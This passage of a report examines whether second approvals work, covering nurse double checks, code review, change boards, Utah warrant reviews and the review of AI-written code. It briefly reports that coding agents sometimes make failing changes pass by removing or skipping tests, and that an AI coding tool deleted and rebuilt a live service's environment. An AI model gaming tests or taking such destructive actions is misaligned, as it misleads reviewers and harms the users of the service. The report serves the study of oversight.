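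Bunn's main objection concerns shirking. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Sagan assumed these numbers, and Bunn knew of no public data on the real ones. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5% of its current level, the force's overall effectiveness rose quickly to nearly 100% as guards were added.

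Even on Sagan's pessimistic numbers, adding a second guard helps. Two guards at 60% each, acting independently, would be 84% effective together, compared with 75% for one. A third adds nothing, and the total falls steeply after the fourth. Sagan's argument is therefore much stronger against a chain of six signatures than against a two-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of the problem and found support for two of Sagan's three dangers, but a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks, which nuclear sites already use to test their defences.

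In a similar study, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. They flew a simple simulated aircraft while an automated aid prompted them to respond to gauges and map points. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

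The second person made no significant difference. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A miss rate of 1.85 in 6 is about 31%, close to the 30% in the example above. Two people watching independently at that rate would both miss only about 0.6 of the six events, far fewer than the pairs missed.

The researchers also tried telling students that they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to each message. Neither significantly reduced errors. Students who learned about the mistakes people typically make with automation followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

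This is good evidence that a second person monitoring can add little, but it doesn't show that an approval gate would fail in the same way. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve while they watched, and only the pilots pressed the buttons, without having to wait for a co-pilot's approval. A bank's checker has to approve a payment before the money moves. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments that also compared people who monitored automation alone with people who had a partner. They examined whether feedback on individual performance could counter "social loafing", the habit of making less effort in a group. Such feedback is worth trying at a gate, because two signatures on one approval make it hard to tell who checked.

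### Double checks on the ward

Hospitals provide the best evidence on two-person checks in everyday work. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied this practice on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers, who did not see the patients' medication charts, recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the charts to find errors.

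To keep checks independent, the hospital's policy told nurses not to share details of the medicine before or during the check, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, 36 (1.0%) got an independent one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none.

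For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check, and they did so for 416. The results differed between the two groups:

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
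| Odds ratio for a more severe error (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double check, after adjustment for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Required checks therefore had no clear benefit, while optional ones were associated with fewer and milder errors. The high error rates include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and many of these would do little harm.

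The difference between the columns can't support a conclusion against mandates, because the requirement came from hospital policy. The study compared a designed gate, the compulsory check, with a voluntary check that wasn't a gate. Staff may assume that a law is involved when there isn't one. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, a nurse said "There's not a law in the land" that required two nurses to check oral medicines. Managers had still refused to drop the rule.

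The apparent benefit of optional checks could also have come from nurses' choices about when to ask for one. They were more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague probably also has time to measure the dose carefully. In a hypothetical example, nurses give 500 doses in calm conditions, with errors in 20%, and 500 in hectic conditions, with errors in 40%. They ask for a check on 40% of the calm doses and 10% of the hectic ones, and the check does nothing. The checked doses would still have a 24% error rate and the unchecked ones 32%, so the check would appear to prevent a quarter of the errors.

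Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but nobody can adjust for everything that leads a nurse to ask for a check. The bias can also make a useful check look less useful than it is, if nurses ask for checks on the doses they are most likely to get wrong. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more checks, perhaps because they were unsure.

Choice also affects the compulsory column. The doses that missed their required check may have been the easy ones, which would hide a benefit, or the rushed ones, which would exaggerate it. Only 231 doses missed the check, and the interval includes a one-third reduction in the odds of an error, so "no clear benefit" is a safer conclusion than "no benefit".

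It is still plausible that letting nurses choose when to ask for a second check helps. A nurse who asks because a dose looks too high gives the colleague a question to answer, rather than just a form to sign because policy requires it. The researchers thought this role for clinical judgement deserved more study. Only a trial that randomly assigned some wards to optional checks could separate its effect from the bias.

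The study also couldn't show whether independent checks work, because nurses did them for only 43 of 5,140 doses across both groups. The researchers had to analyse those checks together with the primed ones.

Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Across the hospital, required checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day, at an estimated cost of A$2.7 million a year. If the optional checks caused the drop from 37 to 29 errors per 100 doses, preventing each error took about 80 minutes of the second nurse's time. That much time might be justified to prevent a serious dose error, but not to prevent a vitamin being given in the wrong form.

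### Other evidence on clinical checks

Randomised evidence on double checks is scarce. Westbrook and colleagues describe a simulation trial by Douglass and colleagues that randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks and planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Random assignment removes the bias from nurses' choices, and the result favours double checks, but the trial was small and most pairs in both groups missed the errors. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second gave false reassurance.

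Reviews have not settled whether double checks reduce medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, most of them observational. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, say the evidence is still insufficient. Their review of 14 studies examined why nurses skip checks and what makes them comply. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that track checks all improved compliance, although the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

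Better compliance may not mean fewer errors. Zhao and colleagues note that studies often count any recorded check as done, whether or not it was independent. The Sydney nurses already completed more than 90% of required checks by that standard. A reminder to sign might raise a hospital's compliance from 90% to 99% by adding only primed checks. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, where hospital staff had to give an opioid safely, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dose.

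Surveys of hospitals are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* covered 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies. Compared with units that double-checked the preparation of every drug, units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year. Units with no double check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If double checks explained the pattern, the units without them should have had the highest odds. Units that think carefully about risky drugs may simply report more of their mistakes.

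Hospitals that drop a double-check rule rarely measure the effect. According to Westbrook and colleagues, a cancer centre in Singapore ended compulsory double checks after staff worried that the checks had become a "ritualistic chant". Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. The fall is mildly reassuring, but the Sydney observers found more than four errors in a typical set of twenty doses that needed a check, so incident reports probably miss nearly all errors.

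Given this evidence, a hospital would do better to make a few checks independent than to require more signatures. For a high-risk infusion, the second nurse could calculate the dose from the prescription and the child's weight before seeing the syringe, then compare the result with the first nurse's. For a familiar cream, one nurse could check the label twice. Westbrook and colleagues point to a similar proposal to match the type of check to the mental task, since calculating a dose and checking a drug name involve different kinds of error.

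The same approach suits other clinical peer review. In radiotherapy, a physicist usually reviews the treatment plan before the patient's first session. A reviewer who reads the finished plan has seen the planner's answer, so the check is primed. Software that recalculates the dose checks the arithmetic more independently. But if a doctor has outlined the tumour in the wrong place, both calculations will use the wrong outline and agree. To catch that error, another doctor has to outline the tumour from the scan without seeing the first attempt. This takes a specialist's time, so it makes most sense where the edge of the tumour is hard to see.

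## Code review and change control

Software organisations have to decide how close an approver should be to the work. A colleague on the same team knows the code and may approve a change within the hour, but tends to share the author's assumptions and often works to the same deadline. A board of managers from across the company knows less about the code but more about what other teams are planning that week. In many large organisations, a colleague reviews the code and a board then approves its release.

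### Peer code review

Peer review starts when a developer opens a pull request and describes what the change does and why. The reviewer can check the code against a description such as "some customers got the discount twice", but has to work out the intention from the code if the description says only "fix discount bug".

Next, a continuous integration (CI) system runs automated tests on every proposed change, feeding the program known inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. It can also enforce limits that a reviewer can't waive. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) suggests blocking any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

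The rest follows the pattern of the refund story. A reviewer, often someone who maintains that part of the program, reads the changed lines (the "diff") and exchanges comments with the author, sometimes over several rounds. After the reviewer approves the change and the author merges it, some companies release it to customers within minutes, while others wait for a scheduled release.

In pair programming, two developers write the code together, and DORA accepts the partner's approval as the review. Nobody has to wait for a reviewer, but the partner has heard all of the author's reasoning and is about as primed by it as a reviewer can be.

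*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. This suggests that reviewers also put a lot of effort into making code clearer or simpler. The figure doesn't measure what share of defects reviewers catch, and even a rare comment could prevent a serious failure.

Some faults are also hard to see in a diff. Suppose a developer changes a function so that it returns prices in pence instead of pounds, and correctly updates the checkout page. The diff looks fine, but an invoicing program that nobody touched now charges customers a hundred times too much. To catch this, the reviewer has to know that the invoicing program uses the function. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that reviewers rarely have time to trace such effects by hand, and that they miss more when developers mix unrelated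 edits into one request. A reviewer who is close to the code has a better chance, but only if they also know the other programs that depend on it.

### Change advisory boards

A change advisory board works on a slower cycle than code review. Suppose a bank wants to move its payments database to new servers. The team submits a change ticket, a formal request that might list the systems affected, the test results, the proposed date and a plan for reversing the move if it fails. A change manager then rates the risk. Routine, low-risk changes often skip the board's meeting because the board has already approved changes of that type. A high-risk or high-impact change counts as "major" and usually needs approval from both management and the board.

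The board meets on Tuesday, with people from operations, security and the business. Someone asks how long the reversal would take. Someone else points out that another team plans to replace network equipment on the same night. The board approves the move but schedules it for the following Sunday, when fewer customers make payments. On Sunday the team moves the database, checks that payments work and closes the ticket.

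In that story the board found the clash with the network team, which no code reviewer could have done because the clash appeared in neither team's code. The board probably did not find any errors in the database scripts, which few of its members could read. DORA likewise says in its guidance that boards are good at spreading news of changes, but that people so far from a change may not understand its implications.

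### What a regulator found at 23 financial firms

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The main sample had 23 firms: eight retail, eight wholesale and seven insurance.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
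|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

An incident here means an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. Even with a rate of 1.6%, the average firm, which made 35,000 changes in the year, had about 80 change-related incidents that customers could notice.

Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board refused none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about how well boards work as a check. It suggested that many boards act more like "flight control", which keeps changes from conflicting but doesn't inspect them.

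Boards with the same approval rate can differ widely in the share of faulty changes they catch. Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and refuses 100 of them, slightly more than the FCA's figure allows. If 3.8% of the 900 approved changes cause incidents, about 34 faulty changes got through. The board caught 100 of 134 faulty changes, or 75%, if all its refusals were correct, but only about 10% if it refused changes at random.

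A board that refused nothing may still have prevented some faults, because a team may test more carefully before a review, and a sceptical member can ask for a better reversal plan before agreeing. A count of approvals does not measure either effect. But it is hard to believe that every major change at a large bank was ready when it reached the board, so a year without refusals should worry the bank.

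#### Why the higher incident rate doesn't condemn boards

Major changes get the most scrutiny and still cause incidents at more than twice the average rate. Firms send changes to a board because they are risky, so the higher rate doesn't show that the scrutiny does harm. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the incidents on the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

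The 3.8% figure could mean that the board prevents incidents or that it causes them. If major changes would cause incidents 6% of the time without a board, the board prevents over a third of them. If the rate without a board would be 3%, the board increases incidents. To find out which, a firm would have to compare major changes that went to the board with similar major changes that didn't, ideally chosen at random, rather than with minor changes.

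The low rate for emergency changes needs the same caution. Firms make these changes quickly, with less scrutiny, and 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly below the average. But the FCA notes that an incident is often already open when staff make an emergency change, which could hide any further problems. Firms also use the label differently. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total but almost 20% at some firms, and a firm that labels ordinary work as an emergency will have a low failure rate for emergencies.

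### The DORA survey

The DORA research programme, whose criticism of outside approval came up in the case against mandates, compared organisations rather than types of change. It examined whether teams that need "external" approval deliver software better or worse than other teams. "External" here means outside the team, so a board or senior manager in the same company counts as external.

Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey. DORA advertised it through email lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling. DORA acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach in which developers and operations staff work closely together and release software often. People at these organisations may already dislike change approval boards.

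Respondents answered rating-scale questions about how their organisation approves changes. They also reported how often it releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how many changes fail and how long repairs take. DORA used the last four answers to sort respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers. The low group, 12% of the sample, typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of its changes failed. In every other group the typical failure rate was 0–15%.

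Respondents whose organisations required external approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved, and were confident of a timely answer, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against formal approval than it appears, because two of the four measures are of speed. An approval step that delayed every release and had no other effect would still move an organisation towards the low group. DORA's finding on failed changes matters more for safety, but it relies on people's estimates of their own organisation's failure rate. It also found no evidence that formal approval reduces failures, which does not prove that approval fails to reduce them.

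#### Which came first

The survey collected data at one point in time, so it can't show whether boards came before poor performance or after it. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases. This would produce a correlation between boards and failure even if boards did no harm.

Old technology could also cause both formal approvals and failed changes. The FCA found that firms with more outdated systems had more failed changes, and a bank that runs payments on thirty-year-old software has good reason to require approval before anyone changes it. DORA's statistical method, partial least squares, uses correlations between survey answers. It can show that the answers are consistent with approvals reducing performance, but they may also be consistent with poor performance leading to more approvals. DORA chose this design because companies won't sacrifice profits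 to serve as a control group, which is a fair reason but doesn't strengthen the evidence.

The following year, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) similarly found that change management was most effective at firms with a lot of automated testing and much less manual approval. Both companies sell automation tools, and this survey, like the earlier one, can't establish cause. Together the surveys justify asking an organisation why it sends every change to a board, but they don't show that it would have fewer failures if it stopped.

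### How delay could cause failures

DORA blames the larger batches that slow approval encourages. Suppose a team finishes one change every working day and its board meets once a fortnight. Ten changes will be ready for each meeting, and the team will probably release them together. If each has a 2% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, then

chance that a release of n changes contains a fault = 1 − 0.98ⁿ,

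which is 2% for a single change and 18% for ten.

That comparison exaggerates the danger, because the team now makes one release where it would have made ten, and it can expect 0.2 faults a fortnight either way. A team that releases monthly can therefore have a higher failure rate per release than one that releases daily without producing more faults.

Larger batches also make faults harder to find and fix. If one change in a release of ten breaks the website, engineers have to work out which one it was, and reversing the release removes the nine sound changes as well. Changes that work separately can also fail in combination. A developer who releases the tenth change alone can test it against the nine already live, but in a batch all ten may be tested together for the first time shortly before release, when there is little time to fix anything.

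DORA's survey supports the link from approvals to larger batches, and the FCA's data, which came from firms' own records of changes and incidents, support the link from larger batches to failures. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer and less serious incidents. However, firms that did more of their development using DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate, which DORA's supporters might find awkward, though the FCA thought its sample was too small to draw a conclusion from this.

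If the explanation is right, the harm comes from waiting for approval, regardless of who gives it. A teammate who took a week would do as much harm as a slow board, and a board member who answered within an hour would do little. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use for emergencies too. A bank that did this would rarely need the late approvals that EU rules allow for emergency changes.

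DORA advises leaving the review of individual changes to teammates and automated tests. Boards would still coordinate teams, help them improve their processes, and decide questions such as whether an early launch justifies the business risk. This division is sensible for most changes because each person judges what they can see. For the bank's database move, though, a board's approval of the date and the reversal plan still seems worth a few days' wait.

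### Reviewing code that AI wrote

DORA's advice works only if a teammate can review a change quickly, which AI agents have made harder. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* says that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, while the number of people available to review their work stays the same. GitHub sells an AI reviewer, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, but other companies report it too. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the number and size of code changes at Meta grew from year to year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded by letting software review some low-risk changes, partly to save human attention for the others.

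Reviewers say the work itself has also become harder. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers. Of those surveyed, 34% said they spent extra effort understanding badly explained pull requests at least half the time, and 42% said this happened more often since AI-assisted writing began. Reviewing interfered with other duties at least half the time for 28%. The paper attributes shallow and missed reviews partly to volume and partly to developers who don't take care of the code they submit.

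A reviewer used to be able to ask the author why a line of code was there. If an agent wrote the line, the person who submitted it may not know, so working beside that person may not give the reviewer access to anyone who understands the code.

Many reviewers therefore set conditions before they start. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 41.8% of respondents required evidence that a known human would maintain AI-written code. Of the respondents, 64.9% put off a review when the AI-generated description was vague, 51.0% when a change altered the program's behaviour but came without tests, and 51.0% when the submitter hadn't divided a very large change into clear parts. These demands are reasonable because they make the submitter do some of the work that an agent made it easy to skip.

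*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities by the time they took, once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower for AI-written code, perhaps because explaining a mistake seems less worthwhile when no colleague will learn from it. Coordinating with others, including the person who prompted the AI, ranked 0.38 places higher. Rankings are relative, so they don't show whether reviewers spent more or less time overall.

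#### Do more faults get through?

An interviewee in *Level Up!* described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in. GitHub warns that the dangerous faults are in code that runs and passes every test but is still wrong, such as a missing permission check in a case the tests don't cover. Agents sometimes get a failing change to pass by removing or skipping the test, so GitHub tells reviewers to look at changes to the tests first. It also cites *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study in which agent-written code contained more duplication than human-written code, although reviewers felt better about approving the agent-written code.

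The best available count doesn't show a surge in faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed pull requests at one large company and checked whether the author of each merged change submitted a bug fix to the same repository within a week. A bug fix was 5.3 percentage points more likely after AI-labelled changes, compared with a base rate of 45.5%. But developers who use AI may submit more of everything, so the study also counted new features, which earlier faults should not affect. These were 4.8 points more likely. After the study adjusted for the extra activity, bug fixes were only 0.3 points more likely, a difference that could easily be chance.

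The researchers call this result suggestive, because they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. The method would also miss fixes by other developers and faults that took months to appear.

A company could count every later fault perfectly and still not know whether review had become weaker. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, so four faulty changes get through in every hundred submitted. If AI lowers the share of faulty changes to 8% but tired reviewers catch only half of them, four in a hundred still get through. The fault rate is the same even though review is worse. The company would notice more faults, however, if developers also submitted twice as many changes, because twice as many faults would then reach customers.

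### Amazon's outages in March 2026

A dispute at Amazon concerned whether a company should require more senior approval for AI-assisted work. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers on 10 March. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had added to the note a requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg's Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back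 in the loop* (2026) adds that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

Amazon rejected much of this account. It said in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI "false". *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon described the meeting as a regular weekly review. The Financial Times agreed that the meeting was weekly, but said that attendance was normally optional and that Treadwell had asked staff to come.

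The note and the company's statement disagree partly over wording. An engineer who acts on bad advice from an AI tool makes an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code, so both could be accurate about that incident. Their accounts of the sign-off requirement are harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped or narrowed, but no public evidence settles this, so Amazon is not a safe example of a company that adopted senior sign-off for AI-assisted work.

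Amazon does seem to have tightened other gates. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme for about 335 critical retail systems, based on internal documents that several outlets had reported. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. This fits Amazon's denial if the extra approvals depended on the system being changed, not on whether AI had helped. Basing approvals on the system is also the better rule, because a broken checkout does the same damage whoever wrote the code, and an engineer may struggle to say which changes count as AI-assisted.

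#### Would senior sign-off have helped?

A senior engineer could have caught the mistake from the wiki by knowing that the page was out of date. That knowledge depends more on familiarity with the system than on rank, so a junior colleague who had used the system the week before might have been better placed to catch it than a senior engineer from another team.

Senior reviewers are also scarce. Suppose one senior engineer supports five juniors, each of whom makes four AI-assisted changes a day. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 400 minutes, or most of an eight-hour day. The senior engineer will either delay the changes or read them faster. DORA's argument about batches applies to the delays.

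Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of press coverage of the outages, attributes some of them to missing or bypassed safeguards, including a rule that two people must authorise a code change. Requiring the second person to be more senior doesn't help if the software lets the first person proceed alone. Amazon said its systems had allowed one engineer's error to spread further than it should have. Limiting how far a single change can spread would address that problem regardless of who approves the change. Treadwell promised lasting safeguards, both fixed and AI-based, along with the temporary "controlled friction".

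Amazon had turned to peer approval after an earlier incident. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a service that customers use to track costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the service's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon played down the effect on customers and attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls, which could have caused trouble with any tool. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so the check applied before any human or AI could delete anything.

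In October 2026 Amazon's senior engineers sent developers a memo about how to measure their work. Terkowitz (2026) published the text in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as metrics and warns against making them targets, although it says they correlate well with useful results. The warning applies especially to reviews, because an engineer can approve twice as many changes in a day by reading half as much of each one.

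## When approval becomes a formality

An approval is a formality if the approver would have given it whatever the evidence showed. If a manager signs forty expense claims without opening them, all forty approvals are formalities, even if every claim was honest. Whether an approval is a formality depends on what the manager would have done with a dishonest claim, and nobody can tell that from the signature.

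An approval can also be a real check for some faults and a formality for others. Suppose the manager checks only the total on each claim and returns anything above £1,000. This stops large claims but can't detect a forged receipt for a £90 dinner.

### Why approvers stop checking

The simplest cause is lack of time, as with the Robodebt staff and the code reviewer who had 500 changes to approve in a day. These people need fewer items to approve or more colleagues to share the work, and training won't help them much.

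Other approvers have enough time but lack the information they need. Jarmak notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hides the evidence. If a payment screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the contract, the approver can't tell whether the amount is right.

An approver may also have no real power to refuse, like the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers prohibited overrides. Approvers who learn that their refusals change nothing have little reason to keep reading what they approve.

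People check less carefully when they don't expect to find a problem, even if they have enough time, information and power. Someone who has approved 300 sound invoices in a row expects the next one to be sound too, and may approve it out of habit, as phone users do when they tap "Allow" on permission requests.

Approvers may also defer to a machine, partly because they don't expect faults from one that is usually right. But people can defer even when they have good reason not to. Crews in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation, for example, followed more than half of the wrong instructions their automated aid gave them.

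### Search warrants in Utah

In the United States, police often need a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement, called an affidavit. The judge decides whether they show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) is the largest study of how judges make this decision. It covers 33,465 applications that police submitted through Utah's electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020, which nearly 120 judges reviewed.

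The judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened and approved one application in ten within a minute. The electronic system probably didn't cause the haste. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings that found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

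The median refusal took 6 minutes 54 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds for the median approval. In theory a refusal could be quicker, since the judge can stop at the first missing element. The researchers think that judges start out expecting to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. The software may also contribute, because a judge who refuses has to give a reason, while the system fills in most of an approved warrant.

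#### Working out whether the judge read it

Utah's system records to the second when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides. The researchers counted the words in each approved affidavit and calculated how fast the judge would have had to read to finish it before deciding. The median affidavit has 979 words, which an average adult would read in about four minutes. Judges probably read legal text faster than that, so the researchers tried speeds of up to 650 words a minute, which is close to skimming. Many approvals were still too quick for a full reading, and the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved.

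The recorded time also includes any time a judge spends editing the warrant or answering the door, so this method can only overstate the reading time, which favors the judges.

Judges and academics who saw early results suggested innocent explanations. Drink-driving warrants are short and nearly identical, for instance, and a judge who sees an application for the second time may need to check only the part that was wrong. The researchers tested these explanations by removing such cases, and the median barely moved:

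| Approved applications | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Drink-driving only | 1 min 58 s |
| Without drink-driving | 3 min 11 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |
| Without near-copies of other applications | 2 min 39 s |

They also used software to separate the facts of each case from the standard wording and the officer's career history. Some judges approved applications too quickly to have read even the facts. One application for a night-time search, in which police could enter without knocking, contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual justification. The judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading it all in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

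A second test checked whether judges spent longer on longer applications, as they should if they read them in full. The correlation was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests "a perfunctory reading". The correlation is weaker evidence than the reading speeds, though, because a few cases like the approved application that stayed open for 43 hours can hide a real relationship. When the researchers adjusted for the judge's background, the district, the type of warrant and other factors, each additional 600 words went with about one more minute of review, a pace closer to scanning than to reading.

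#### What if officers apply only when the case is strong?

A high approval rate might mean that officers prepare their applications well, because they want a quick answer and don't want a court to throw out the evidence later. If only 2% of applications were weak, a perfect judge would approve 98%. A strict judge might cause a high approval rate by discouraging weak applications. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of the result.

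It doesn't explain how a judge could know that an application was strong without reading it. Officers also have less reason to be careful if they can avoid scrutiny, and several told the researchers that they held applications back until a more favourable judge came on shift. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly everything and others less than 80%. That gap may understate how much the judges differed, because the lenient ones would have received more of the weak applications.

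The study can't show how many bad warrants got through. The researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random and found that most were justified, but several had very little basis. They also read a separate sample of warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One of these, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without naming its owner, so on paper it covered anyone's.

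Utah's judges refused between 6% and 7% of first submissions, so their approval was not entirely a formality. But judges couldn't catch faults in the part of an affidavit that they didn't read.

### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose 1,000 items reach a gate, 20 of them are faulty, and the approver never refuses a sound one. An approver who catches 80% of the faulty items refuses 16 and approves 98.4% of the total, while one who catches only 10% refuses 2 and approves 99.8%.

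| Faulty items in 1,000 | Catch rate | Items refused | Approval rate | Faults let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 98.4% | 4 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 99.8% | 18 |
| 160 | 10% | 16 | 98.4% | 144 |

The first gate is eight times as good as the second at catching faults, yet their approval rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points. A manager who saw the rate rise from 98.4% to 99.8% might reasonably think that the proposers had become more careful. The first and third gates have the same approval rate, although the third lets through 36 times as many faults. Judging a change board by how many changes it refuses has the same problem.

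A target for refusals would make things worse. If the second approver had to bring the approval rate down to 95%, the easiest way would be to refuse another 48 items at random, and on average 47 of those would be sound.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI agents, proposes that a firm's claim about how independently an agent works should fail if approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". The rule is sensible, but a log that contains only decisions can't show whether acceptance was reflexive.

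### Rare faults are easier to miss

Psychologists study the effect of low expectations by asking people to look for things that are rarely there. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Real targets can be even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

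At those miss rates, 1,000 images with 500 targets would produce 35 misses, and 1,000 images with 10 targets would produce 3. Fewer faults get through when faults are rare, but the check catches a smaller share of them and takes about as much work. A company's reviewers may therefore become less effective as its developers become more careful.

People might miss rare targets because they get worse at seeing them or because they become more inclined to answer "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people much more inclined to answer "nothing there", with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large for psychology. The ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change (0.13, interval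 −0.11 to 0.37). Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they were right, because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Most approvers get much slower feedback, so the effect may be smaller at work than in the laboratory.

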